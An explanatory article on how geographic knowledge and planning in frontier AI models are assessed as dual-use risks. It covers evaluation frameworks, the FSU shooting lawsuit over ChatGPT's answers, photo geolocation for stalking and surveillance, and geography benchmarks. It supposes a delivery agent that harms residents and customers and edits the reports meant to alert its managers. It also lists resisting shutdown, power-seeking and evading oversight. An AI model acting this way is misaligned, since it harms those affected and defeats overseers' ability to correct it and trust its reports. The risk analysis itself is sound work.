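# Geographic and planning knowledge in frontier AI models as a dual-use risk, and how dangerous capabilities are assessed before release

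## How ordinary knowledge can become a risk

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, learn a great deal of ordinary knowledge in training, such as how far apart two cities are and which roads join them. Assessing a model for dangerous capabilities means checking, preferably before its release, whether anything it can do could cause or enable serious harm. *GPT4GEO* (2023), by Roberts, Lüddecke and colleagues, examined what OpenAI's model GPT-4 knew about the world's places and how well it could reason with that knowledge. The paper's "Broader Impacts" section warns that the geographic knowledge and planning ability of later models might become a significant risk "through misuse or misalignment".

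The warning was given without a mechanism, only a citation to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues. That paper has 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. Judging whether the warning was sound has to start with the paper and the older idea of dual use it rests on.

### Dual use

Something is dual-use when it can be used for both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a visitor who wants to avoid the lunch queue and a person planning to attack a crowd might both ask a chatbot when a certain building is busiest. They need the same answer, and any harm comes from what they do with it.

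A real case resembles this example. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026), an Associated Press report, covers a suit against OpenAI by the widow of one of two men killed in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The suit alleges that the accused, a student there, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. OpenAI denied wrongdoing. Its spokesman said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available in public sources and had not encouraged any harmful activity. The accused has pleaded not guilty.

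The case involves more than innocuous facts, because state authorities say that ChatGPT also gave the shooter information about weapons. But it does show how the two sides of a dual-use dispute tend to argue about different things. OpenAI defends the content of each answer, while the widow's suit concerns the whole conversation and asks for guardrails that would alert someone when the police may need to investigate a specific plan for imminent harm. One can accept that every answer was public and still think the developer ought to notice when one user receives a series of them. Public availability does weaken the claim that the model made an attack possible, but nobody can tell from the replies alone whether the model made it easier.

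If a developer trained its model never to discuss how busy a building is, every visitor would lose a useful answer, and by OpenAI's account the attacker could still look in plenty of other places. Deciding whether to withhold an answer is harder for geography than for nerve agent recipes, which hardly anyone has a good reason to request, because most questions about geography are legitimate.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

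Shevlane and colleagues divide the assessment of a model into two parts. "Dangerous capability evaluations" test to what extent the model could cause extreme harm, and "alignment evaluations" test its propensity to apply its capabilities harmfully. Testers need both, because a good result on one implies nothing about the other. A model may be able to break into computer networks but decline whenever a user asks it to, or it may go along with every harmful request but be too weak to help.

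The phrase in *GPT4GEO* draws a different line, between two ways in which harm can come about. In misuse, a person uses the model for a harmful end. In misalignment, the model pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend. The question about the busy building is a case of possible misuse. For misalignment one has to imagine something else, perhaps a model that runs a company's deliveries and has come to pursue some goal of its own, so that its knowledge of places and routes serves that goal although no user has asked for anything harmful. (The illustration is only that. Neither paper contains such a case.)

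It is tempting to match the two divisions up, with capability tests for misuse and alignment tests for misalignment. That would be a mistake. The behaviours that Shevlane and colleagues want alignment evaluations to look for do include the ones a reader would expect:

- pursuing long-term, real-world goals that neither the developer nor the user supplied
- seeking power
- resisting being shut down
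- colluding with other AI systems against human interests.

But they also want to know whether the model resists malicious users trying to access its dangerous capabilities, which bears directly on misuse. Capability matters for both misuse and misalignment, since a misaligned model that can do little harm is not much of a threat.

A good result on an alignment evaluation does not rule out misuse either. A user who conceals a harmful purpose can ask an ordinary question, such as when the student union fills up, and a model with no harmful inclination would still answer it. This is the main reason ordinary knowledge is hard for the scheme to handle, since refusal works best when the request reveals the user's purpose.

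The scheme also leaves aside two kinds of risk. The first is structural risk, which depends heavily on how an AI system interacts with larger social, political and economic forces. Shevlane and colleagues think testing the model reveals less about this kind. The second is harm from models that perform important tasks incompetently, for which they expect existing tests of accuracy and robustness to be the most relevant. A model that sends a hiker over a closed mountain pass belongs in the second group, whereas the warning in *GPT4GEO* concerns models that are good at geography.

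### Extreme risk and the list of dangerous capabilities

Shevlane and colleagues use "extreme" for risks that would be extremely large in scale, even relative to the scale of a model's deployment. They suggest judging scale by the size of the impact, such as tens of thousands of lives lost or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. They also suggest judging it by how badly the harm disrupts the social and political order, for example if states go to war, public debate becomes much worse, or people and the institutions they run lose much of their power.

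They chose this focus partly because very few existing tests covered harm on such a scale, although many researchers took the possibility seriously. In a 2022 survey they cite, 36% of the AI researchers who responded thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey measures concern and is only weak evidence of how probable such a catastrophe is.

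The bar is tens of thousands of deaths, so serious harms can fall far below it. The Florida State shooting killed two people and wounded six, and a stalker who works out where someone lives harms that one person.

Their list of dangerous capabilities has nine entries, here in shortened form:

- cyber-offence: finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and evading detection once inside
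- deception: building believable falsehoods, predicting their effect on people, and impersonating a human
- persuasion and manipulation: shaping what people believe, and getting them to do things they otherwise would not
- political strategy: the social modelling and planning that an actor needs to gain and use political influence
- weapons acquisition: gaining access to existing weapons, or helping to build new ones
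- long-horizon planning: making plans of many interdependent steps, in many domains, and adapting them to obstacles
- AI development: building new AI systems with dangerous capabilities, or adapting existing ones
- situational awareness: telling training, testing and deployment apart, and knowing about itself and its surroundings
- self-proliferation: breaking out of its local environment, obtaining money and computing power, and running other AI systems.

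Most of these are offensive skills, but situational awareness is included because it would help a misaligned system evade human oversight.

Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities. They note that a model need not have all of them, since the user, hired workers or other AI systems can supply some. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. A developer that wants to deploy such a model would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended.

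### From test results to decisions

The scheme uses the tests to guide developers' decisions at several points in a model's life. Before a large training run, developers test earlier and smaller models for warning signs and try to forecast how the planned model will turn out. They repeat the tests at regular intervals during the run. If the results are worrying enough, they delay or pause the run, study why the problem arose, change the training method, or settle for a weaker model. Shevlane and colleagues add that the change should address the underlying fault, because a model that has only learned to pass the available tests may be as dangerous as before.

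Deploying a model, or making it available for use, calls for a new risk assessment. Assessors ask whether the model is safe to deploy and, if so, with what guardrails. Ideally, the developer widens access gradually as evidence of safety grows and keeps testing afterwards, because users find unforeseen applications and the developer may update the model or connect it to new tools. Use inside the company could also require testing first, because a coding assistant that can plant subtle flaws in its developer's software is dangerous even before customers have access to it.

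Security decisions follow from the same results. A model that may have dangerous capabilities needs protection from insiders and outside attackers. Shevlane and colleagues also want developers to treat the model itself as a possible source of harm. They suggest measures such as tightly controlling its access to networks and tools and having a way to disable it quickly.

The developer should also report results to outsiders, but the tests can themselves be dual-use. Someone could train a model on a dataset that researchers built to measure a dangerous capability, and the techniques testers use to draw a hidden ability out of one model could help a bad actor do the same with a similar one. Openness about the tests can therefore conflict with safety. The paper recommends caution about what to share but doesn't claim to resolve this conflict.

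### Where geography and planning stand

*GPT4GEO* warns about both geographic knowledge and long-horizon planning, but only long-horizon planning is on the list.

The planning half has support, but that support is narrower than it first appears. Shevlane and colleagues describe planning that unfolds over long periods or involves many interdependent steps. The model adapts sensibly to unexpected obstacles and adversaries, copes with novel settings, and does not rely heavily on trial and error. A model that produces a sound itinerary between two cities shows some ability to plan, but does not demonstrate this capability. A route-finding test therefore cannot establish the dangerous capability. To do that, a test would have to include unexpected obstacles and adversaries.

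The closest the list comes to geography is a detail under situational awareness, that a model might know where its developer's servers are located. General knowledge of the world's places seems to belong with the many "generically useful capabilities", such as browsing the internet and understanding text, that the authors deliberately omitted while granting that they may be relevant to harm. The list is explicitly non-exhaustive, and the authors concede that it is difficult to anticipate every plausible pathway to extreme risk. The omission therefore doesn't show that geography is safe, but the citation alone cannot support the geographic half of the warning.

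Later lists are much the same. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The code's Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to providers of the most advanced models, lists 14 capabilities as potential sources of systemic risk, including long-horizon planning but not geography. The omission is more informative here than in the earlier list, because this one includes some generally useful abilities, such as using tools and processing images as well as text, so a policy of leaving out ordinary skills cannot explain it. This list, too, is explicitly non-exhaustive. Companies' own policies concentrate on a few severe dangers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024)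 gives biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research as examples.

None of this refutes Roberts and colleagues, but it suggests that geographic knowledge, if it is dangerous, is dangerous in combination with other capabilities. It could make a plan workable that would otherwise fail, and a strong planner is presumably more capable of harm with it than without it. But if a user can borrow that knowledge from an ordinary map, a model that also has it may not remove any obstacle.

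The warning lacks a threat model, an explanation of how the capability would lead to harm that specifies the actor, the obstacle the AI model removes and the size of the harm. The size is especially unclear, because Roberts and colleagues wrote of "significant" risk but cited a paper about extreme risk, without saying which they meant. A reader thinking of mass casualties will probably consider geography a minor contributor, while one thinking of a single person in hiding may well disagree. The code's Safety and Security chapter gives the latter view some support, since its examples of risks include risks to privacy and the protection of personal data.

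Assessing such a skill takes several steps, which must be done in order. The assessors choose which harms to test for and write a threat model for each. They measure the skill, test whether the model helps with harmful requests, and then test whether that help makes a difference to the person who receives it. The developer sets a threshold, the level of capability at which it will add safeguards or withhold the model. It then decides whether to release the model and monitors what happens afterwards.

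## Deciding which harms to test for

People can misuse a fact about a place in more ways than any developer could test for, so the developer has to choose. A threat model makes the choice easier to defend, because whoever proposes a harm has to spell out how it would come about. For a skill as common as geography, the threat model should answer four questions:

- Who would do the harm, and what can that person or group already do?
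- Which obstacle would the model remove?
- How else could they get past it, for instance with a map, a search engine or their own knowledge of the area?
- How many people would suffer, and how badly?

Asking whether the same information is available elsewhere probably rules out the most candidate harms. Maps and search engines are free and good, and people who live near a target often know it better than any model.

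### Writing a threat model

The actor is a sensible starting point because the other answers depend on it. A jealous former partner and an intelligence service may both want to know where someone took a photograph, but the service already employs people who can work it out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends describing actors by several separate attributes, each divided into tiers, and using these profiles to design a model's tests. The paper focuses on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. After releasing such a model, a developer cannot recall it or monitor its use, so the developer needs to think about likely users beforehand.

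The remaining answers can be put in numbers, at least in principle. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks the risk from a given type of attack into four factors, which multiply together:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The modellers first estimate the factors for actors who use little or no AI, which gives a baseline. They then ask experts how much evidence about a model, such as its benchmark score, should change each factor. The difference between the new total and the baseline is the risk that AI adds.

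A model can add risk without making any single attempt more likely to succeed, because it may lead more people to try or make each success more harmful. For example, knowing when a building is busiest doesn't help an attacker get a weapon, but it can increase the number of people exposed to an attack.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) contrasts this approach with the usual practice of AI companies, which define capability thresholds and test whether a model has reached them. Analyses based on thresholds often miss how actors behave, which targets they choose and the precise path to harm. Both papers apply their method to cyberattacks. Figures for stalking or surveillance drawn from that work would be falsely precise, so the four chains below are described in words.

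### Finding a person from photographs

Suppose a woman has moved to another town to escape a stalker, and she posts a photograph of the view from her new balcony. The stalker doesn't recognise the view, so he needs image geolocation, which means inferring where someone took a photograph from what it shows, without location metadata. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, may be able to do this for him. Finding her this way depends almost entirely on knowledge of places, with little need for planning.

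According to *GEO-Detective* (2026), which presents an AI agent for locating images, early geolocation methods required expert effort, whereas large vision-language models give ordinary users accurate results. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025), Grainge, Waheed and colleagues list stalking among the risks and expect the models to become more precise.

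A stalker who uses a model to locate a woman from a photograph could also ask her friends or look her up in a directory. But a woman in hiding has probably closed off those routes, so the photograph may be his only lead. The same model would give him almost no extra help in finding someone whose address is public. The threat model should therefore specify the target, because an average over all targets would understate the danger to the people most at risk.

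Even if the model correctly identifies where a photograph was taken, a man using it to find a woman still faces obstacles. The photograph may be old. The name of a large city is much less specific than an address, although the name of a village may be enough. He still has to travel there and find her without anyone stopping him. If he succeeds, he harms one person and perhaps her family.

A government tracking dissidents abroad also wants to work out where photographs were taken. Its analysts can locate a difficult photograph by hand, so a model helps little with any one picture. But it doesn't have enough analysts to examine every picture that thousands of exiles and their relatives post. Because the obstacle is the cost of labour, a model that is somewhat worse than a trained analyst could still be valuable if it is much cheaper.

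A government tracking dissidents abroad could use a model's geographic knowledge to work out where their photographs were taken. Its own staff can link the locations into a record of someone's movements and decide whom to pursue, so the model need not be good at planning. The government also has to know which accounts belong to dissidents, and to reach people who live under another country's laws. Informers and intercepted communications may already give it better information than photographs would.

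Counting the people that geolocation finds would not capture all the harm it does. *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026), a report by the campaigning organisation Privacy International and researchers at three universities, warns that geolocation may have chilling effects on freedom of expression and assembly. A dissident who stops posting or stays away from a protest for fear of being located is harmed even if no official ever looks at her photographs.

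The report came out of a project that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded. Its taxonomy of privacy risks has twelve entries, which fall roughly into four groups (the grouping is not the report's own):

- what people and institutions may do with a location: identify or re-identify someone, track them, carry out authoritarian surveillance, make gendered threats, or exploit the information commercially
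- what may leak from the model or its training data: risks from training data and model release, memorised data, membership inference (working out whether a particular item was in the training data), and model inversion (reconstructing such data from the model)
- wider effects: structural biases in the data, and psychological and social impacts
- dual-use risks.

The taxonomy is broader than a list of threat models. Several of its entries include no actor, and the leakage entries apply to any model trained on personal data, whether or not it can work out where a photograph was taken. The taxonomy is best used as a source of candidate harms to test for. For example, an assessor could develop "gendered threats" into a threat model such as the stalker's chain by asking who would make the threats, what stops them now and what a model would change.

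### Choosing a place and a time

A lone attacker who wants to hurt strangers needs geographic knowledge to work out where and when people gather. He also needs to plan his preparations, though a simple attack may require very little planning. His larger obstacles are obtaining a weapon, avoiding notice and being willing to go through with the attack. He can find a place and time without an AI model by checking opening hours, using online maps or going to look.

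The Florida State University shooting of April 2025 shows that the path from a model's answers to an attack can depend very little on the model's knowledge of geography. According to chat logs that Mother Jones described in August 2026, the accused used ChatGPT for nearly three hours on the morning of the attack. He asked eight questions about firearms and 11 about mass shootings, including how the media and the public would react to an attack at the university. Late in the morning, after questions about a racist massacre and about school shooters in Florida's prisons, he asked when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT described activities there and listed weekday lunchtimes among the busiest periods. He asked his last question, about a weapon, at 11:53, and the attack began about three minutes later.

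Phoenix Ikner, the accused FSU shooter, has pleaded not guilty. WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing* reports that his trial is set to start on 8 June 2027 and that his lawyers want the state to disclose evidence from its investigation and lawsuit concerning ChatGPT. The ChatGPT logs may therefore matter to his case as well as to the claims against OpenAI.

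OpenAI's position is that ChatGPT did nothing wrong, because the answer was ordinary and freely available. In a statement in Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), the company adds that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every day for legitimate purposes. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) extends the defence to the surrounding questions, arguing that most people who contemplate suicide do not become mass shooters, and that someone afraid of a school shooting could easily wonder what would happen after one. It also points out that nobody has established whether ChatGPT could recall the earlier conversations when a later one began.

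OpenAI has made related arguments in court, saying that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). After the plaintiffs amended their suits, OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

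The opposing view is that the conversation should have changed ChatGPT's reply. The Decoder reports that the plaintiffs describe ChatGPT as an active product that shapes conversations. They can point to the logs, which Mother Jones reports include dozens of conversations over the previous year that showed the accused to be lonely, suicidal and focused on extremist violence. ChatGPT did suggest crisis hotlines and other support, but on the morning of the attack it answered each question in detail.

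WLRN's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying that the company builds ChatGPT "to understand people's intent". If so, it is fair to judge ChatGPT on how it interpreted the questions as a group. Reason's doubt about ChatGPT's memory is a fair objection to relying on the whole year of messages, but a weaker objection to relying on the questions from that last morning, at least if they were in the same conversation.

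Most troubled people are harmless, which is a strong argument against reporting them all to the police but a much weaker one against ChatGPT declining to say when a building is full, or asking why the user wants to know. A frightened student who got no answer would lose very little. Whether a developer should call the police is a harder question, which also arose over the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Florida has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. Hindsight may also distort judgments of what ChatGPT or its developer should have done, since anyone who reads the logs now knows what happened that morning.

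A different reply probably would not have prevented the attack. The accused was a student at the university and could have learned when the student union was busiest by going there. The Florida State attack is therefore a weak example of dangerous geographic knowledge, because someone who knew the campus could easily have found the information without a model.

The model may have removed some other obstacle. For an earlier article, Mother Jones interviewed specialists in threat assessment, who try to identify people likely to commit violence. One of them, Andrea Ringrose, said that vulnerable people can now put together in minutes a plan they could not have made themselves. Another said that technical information from a chatbot also makes insecure people feel powerful. If they are right, the model helps people assemble plans and encourages them, and comparing each answer with a search engine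 would miss both effects. However, the evidence comes largely from confidential cases, and one practitioner cautioned that individual examples do not prove that the technology alone can cause violence. An attacker's chats also give only a partial picture of his life.

### When the agent's own plans go wrong

The remaining chain has no attacker, so a threat model in the usual form fits it badly. Suppose the model that runs a company's deliveries, from the earlier example, is an autonomous agent, an AI system that carries out a long task with little supervision, and has been told to cut delays. Over several weeks, without anyone asking it to, it reroutes lorries through residential streets, cancels deliveries to remote customers because they worsen its average, and edits the reports that would have alerted its managers.

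*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) prefers the term "risk pathway modelling" because "threat modelling" implies a threat actor, and some risks from AI have no clear one. Risk pathway modelling maps, step by step, how a risk progresses from its source in the system to the final harm. For the delivery agent, an assessor would ask about the agent's permissions (what it can spend, which systems it can change and who checks its work) instead of an actor's abilities.

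The agent needs geographic knowledge to choose the routes and identify remote customers, but it can look this up, so a model that had memorised less geography would be almost as capable of harm. Planning matters far more, because to do lasting damage the agent has to keep to its goal over many steps and adapt when something blocks it. This is close to the long-horizon planning on Shevlane and colleagues' list.

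Testers should therefore look for an agent that plans well towards an end nobody intended, rather than one that merely plans badly. Its remaining obstacles are spending limits, human approval and the physical world, where drivers may refuse an absurd instruction. The number of people it could harm depends mostly on how much the company lets it control.

### Small, frequent harms and rare catastrophes

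Most of the harms in these chains are small compared with those that formal assessments look for. The surveillance chain can affect thousands of people, and an agent with enough control might do more harm, but neither is easily classed with the mass-casualty events central to Shevlane and colleagues' account of extreme risk.

Some company policies build this choice of scale into the method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that defines threat modelling as identifying how actors could use frontier AI to cause catastrophic outcomes. The developer then considers whether the model could "uniquely enable" the scenario. Ordinary place knowledge meets neither criterion, because a single stalking case is not a catastrophe and a human expert could have worked out where the photograph was taken.

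However, "uniquely" should be judged against what the particular actor could otherwise have managed, which is the purpose of the baseline. If the stalker has no access to an expert, it is little reassurance that one somewhere could do the job.

Calculating expected harm shows how small harms can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people each try once a year to find someone who is hiding from them, and that a model raises their chance of success from 5% to 6%. Each year, 100 more people would be found. Now suppose that one group a year attempts an attack that would kill 20,000 people, and that a model raises its chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. The expected toll would rise by 20 deaths a year. These totals measure different harms, and an attack on that scale would also disrupt a whole society, but a developer that looks only at harm per event would never compare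 them.

There is a reasonable case for concentrating on catastrophes before release, because a developer can't let one happen in order to learn from it but can correct a smaller problem when reports arrive. With an open-weight model, the developer largely loses the ability to make corrections after release. Even a developer that keeps control of its model may be unable to correct the stalker's chain, because the victim may never learn how he found her and so not report it. In the Florida State case, the public could argue about ChatGPT's part because investigators had the chat logs.

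Developers can test for smaller harms as well as catastrophic ones. The first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, covered developing a novel biological weapon alongside current harms such as sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent. A developer could likewise treat locating private individuals as a harm worth testing for, without claiming that it is catastrophic.

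Each chain would need a different test. For the stalker, testers need to give the model photographs like the ones private people post, and compare its results with what an untrained person can find without it. For the state, they need to measure the cost and accuracy of locating thousands of pictures. For the lone attacker, they need to test whole conversations, since the question about the student union looks harmless by itself. For the agent, they would have to set a long task and put obstacles in its way, because a quiz about capital cities would be useless.

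## Measuring what a model knows about places and routes

*GPT4GEO* tested GPT-4 without internet access or images, so its answers had to come from what it had learned in training. The first half of the paper is close to a basic geography quiz, starting with plain facts such as the populations of countries. Later questions covered tasks that a travel agent or a logistics analyst might do.

### Scoring a wrong answer

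For quantities such as populations and heights, the paper reports relative error:

relative error = 100% × |true value − model's value| ÷ true value

If a country has 50 million people and the model answers 48 million, the relative error is 4%.

For locations, testers use distance error, the distance over the earth's surface between the guessed and the true location. They calculate it with the haversine formula, which *From Pixels to Places* (2025) gives as

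d = 2r · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φₚ · cos φₜ · sin²(Δλ/2) )

Here φ is latitude and λ is longitude, the subscripts p and t mark the predicted and true positions, Δ is the difference between them, and r is the earth's mean radius, 6,371 km. Suppose a town lies at 60° north, 10° east, and the model's answer is 60° north, 12° east. The latitudes match, so the first term under the root is zero, and d = 2 × 6,371 × arcsin(0.5 × sin 1°), or about 111 km. On the equator the same two-degree error would be about 222 km, because lines of longitude converge towards the poles.

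Percentage errors can be misleading for distances. Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) point out in *GPSBench*, a later test of 14 models, that a 5% error is 5 km on a 100 km trip but 500 km on a 10,000 km trip.

### GPT-4's facts

GPT-4 was most accurate on the heights of the 300 tallest mountains, with a mean relative error of 0.07%, or less than 6 metres for an 8,000-metre peak. Its mean error was under 2% for life expectancy, about 3% for land area and 3.61% for country populations. For carbon dioxide emissions per person, the mean error was over 20%, and the estimates for two countries were off by more than 150%. One likely reason is that thousands of web pages give the same height for a mountain, while emissions change every year and fewer pages quote them.

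The testers then asked GPT-4 for the coordinates of 160 settlements, ranging from the most to the least populous in their data. Its answers were less accurate for smaller settlements, and the worst was off by about 4,000 km. When the testers instead gave it coordinates and asked for the settlement, it usually named the wrong one.

They also asked for the straight-line distance between pairs of cities, with 40 pairs for each continent and city size. The table gives the average relative error as a percentage.

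| Continent | Under 20,000 people | Under 100,000 | Under 500,000 | Over 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 17.2* | 19.3 | 12.4* | 14.2 |
| North America | 51.0 | 51.7 | 11.1 | 12.6 |
| South America | 32.0 | 44.5 | 28.6* | 20.4 |
| Asia | 33.7 | 27.3 | 24.8 | 18.3 |
| Africa | 33.4 | 25.9 | 23.5 | 18.3 |
| Oceania | 21.1* | 25.7* | 12.4* | 0.6* |

The asterisks mark answers to a question that the testers reworded because ChatGPT had started refusing to give distances. GPT-4 did much better than chance. In one European sample its error was 22.8%, while shuffling the true distances among the pairs produced an error of 152%. However, 22.8% is higher than any European figure in the table, so small differences between cells mean little. The 0.6% for Oceania probably reflects how few cities of that size the region has.

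The wording of a question could matter as much as its subject. Given ten coordinates along a line across northern Italy, GPT-4 estimated the elevations fairly well. Given only the line's endpoints, it described a steady climb from 200 to 1,800 metres, although the line ends in the Adriatic Sea. An assessor who tried only the second wording would have concluded that GPT-4 knew almost nothing about the terrain.

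### Routes, networks and a puzzle

GPT-4 gave a realistic route for a train journey from Serbia to Dublin, through Budapest, Vienna, Frankfurt, Brussels and London, with a ferry at the end. Its route from Lyon to Warsaw closely matched the one on Google Maps. It was less reliable on local detail. For a bus trip across London, it chose buses that run between the places it named but sent the traveller to the wrong stop.

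The testers also had GPT-4 reconstruct the Hong Kong metro. They first asked for the names of the stations on each line, then for their coordinates. The map included every station except those added after 2021. The stations were in the right order except where lines forked, though some were in the wrong position. When the testers asked for coordinates without first asking for names, GPT-4 left out 30–40% of the stations on a line.

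GPT-4 produced a world map of the semiconductor supply chain from a single prompt, covering design, materials and manufacturing. It put most of the critical parts in the right places, but it labelled lithium production as Australian and gave coordinates near China.

GPT-4 then failed a puzzle that required no geographic knowledge. The testers described a hotel and eight tourist attractions in Hong Kong, identified only by letters, and listed the walking times on the 12 paths between them. They asked for the quickest round trip that visits every attraction, and separately for the quickest one that covers every path. GPT-4 could correctly restate which places were linked and how long each path took, but its routes included unnecessary slow paths or missed required ones.

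The second problem is small enough to solve by hand. Walking every path once takes 54 units of time. Two of the attractions have an odd number of paths, so a walker returning to the hotel must make one extra trip between them. The direct path takes 9 units, but a detour through two other attractions takes 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the best round trip takes 62. Finding this answer takes patience, and knowing Hong Kong doesn't help.

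### Memory or reasoning

GPT-4 could plan a journey across Europe but not a walk among nine lettered points. Travel websites describe the legs of the European journey many times over, so a model can assemble the route largely from memory, but nobody had written about the lettered points. *GPT4GEO* therefore examines how far GPT-4 solved its tasks by memorisation rather than reasoning. It tentatively concludes that GPT-4 seems to have memorised some things, but that the tasks are too varied for it to have memorised everything.

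Whether a model can reason about places or only recall facts about them matters for dangerous capabilities, because a model that reasons could produce a plan that no web page contains. Recall alone can give a user little that isn't already written down.

One of the successes the paper reports is less convincing than it seems. A well-known riddle asks where a traveller can go one mile south, one mile west and one mile north and end up at the starting point. The usual answer is the North Pole. The testers reworded the riddle to make recall less likely, and they count GPT-4's reply as correct. But in the reply, the traveller starts south of the North Pole and goes south to reach it, which is impossible. The reply also describes starting points near the South Pole, and that part is mostly right. GPT-4 appears to have remembered the answer without being able to work through it.

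Later experiments suggest that recall and reasoning are not the only possibilities. The blog post *how does a blind model see the earth* asked dozens of language models whether a given latitude and longitude was over land or water, one point at a time, and mapped the answers. Small models produced smooth blobs roughly where the continents are. If they had memorised only the positions of cities, the maps would probably show specks of land around those cities instead. Larger models mostly had sharper coastlines. A reader fairly objected that training text contains plenty of coordinate tables, but a model still has to fill in the gaps between the entries, which takes more than looking up a fact but far less than solving the walking puzzle.

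Truong and colleagues tested for memorisation more directly by shifting the coordinates in their questions by random amounts, typically up to about a kilometre. The models' accuracy at naming the place hardly changed. This is weaker evidence of genuine understanding than they suggest, because a kilometre is less than a hundredth of a degree of latitude, so a model that had memorised coordinates to one decimal place would usually pass too. In a better test, they gave models a city's name and latitude and asked for the longitude. On average, only 8.3% of answers were within a tenth of a degree, which makes it unlikely that the models had simply stored a database of places.

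*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether models hold a coherent picture of space or a mass of associations between texts and locations, a question that remains open.

*GPT4GEO* is also a poor basis for settling the matter. GPT-4's answers varied from run to run and OpenAI kept updating the model, so nobody can fully reproduce the results. Many of the applied tests were single examples that the testers judged by eye. *GPT4GEO* says its mostly qualitative approach rules out comprehensive claims about what GPT-4 knows.

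### Reading a map

The testers did not yet have access to GPT-4's image input. Later in 2023, Roberts, Lüddecke and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4V, which accepts images, and several open models in *Charting New Territories*. They made many of the test images themselves so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They used maps, flags and satellite pictures, as well as photographs, which call for a somewhat different skill.

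In one experiment, testers asked GPT-4V to place Europe's capitals on a numbered grid. Given only a written description of the map, it put every capital in the right cell by recalling each city's approximate coordinates and converting them to grid positions. When the testers showed it the map itself, it got only Madrid right. GPT-4V clearly had the knowledge to place the capitals, but the picture made its answers worse.

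GPT-4V also did badly on other map tasks. The testers put ten coloured dots on a map of each continent, drew each map in five projections, and asked for the dots' coordinates. The mean distance error was 1,309 km for Europe and 6,703 km for Africa. The model often confused continents, and it placed dots from one map of Africa in the Americas. On about 25 street maps with a marked start and finish, every walking route it suggested was wrong.

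*GPT4GEO* found no consistent differences between continents in its factual tasks, but Roberts and colleagues later found clear ones. GPT-4V was 61 percentage points less accurate on African flags than human players of an online quiz. The human figures are rough, and the size and resolution of the images may have contributed to the gap, but the authors suspect that Africa was less well represented in the training data.

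### Which of GPT-4's failures remain

Newer models are much better at calculating distances, although GPT-5.1's result can't be fairly compared with GPT-4's. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 99.9% in the test by Truong and colleagues, where the score is 100% minus the average percentage error. It was given both sets of coordinates and only had to do the geometry, whereas GPT-4 was given the names of two cities and had to recall where they were. Results also varied widely among the 14 models in the test by Truong and colleagues.

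Naming a place from its coordinates is still hard for the models. They identified the right country in 59–97% of cases and the right state or province in 26–73%, but the exact city in only 1–23%. The scoring gives no credit for a neighbouring city. The answer to one sample question is a suburb across the river from Porto, so a reply of "Porto" would score zero, even though it would be good enough for many purposes, including some harmful ones.

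In *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025), two models repeatedly estimated the position of a single famous landmark, with typical errors of about 270 metres for one and 320 metres for the other. A model would score far better on a test of landmarks than on a test of small towns.

Models also remain more accurate about some parts of the world than others. In the same test of 14 models, they named the exact city an average of 14.7% of the time in North America and 2.6% in South Asia. Results on simple calculations with coordinates varied much less by region, which suggests gaps in knowledge rather than in arithmetic. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) tested models on reconstructing routes people had travelled and also found worse results for the Global South, with gaps of up to 50% between Africa and North America for some models.

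Models get many geographic questions wrong even when they are given the relevant facts. *MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) contains 46,060 questions about places in 201 countries and territories. Without tools, Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 22.7% exactly. Accuracy stayed below two thirds even when the testers supplied the facts and let the models run code, so the researchers conclude that the models mainly lack the ability to compute with geographic facts. Supplying the facts also widened the gap between rich and poor regions, which one would expect to narrow if missing facts were the only problem.

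The overall score probably understates the models' practical ability. Some questions require the code of a cell in a global grid, which few people need. Accuracy on grid and shape questions stayed below 30% even when the models had the facts and tools, but it reached 94% on questions about coordinates.

It is less clear whether models do better when they reason at length before answering. Böckling and colleagues found little benefit. But *GeoBenchLLM* (2026), which tested models with up to 120 billion parameters, reports that small models may catch up with large ones only when they reason first, especially on reasoning and applied tasks. The two benchmarks use different questions and mostly different models, so both results could be right.

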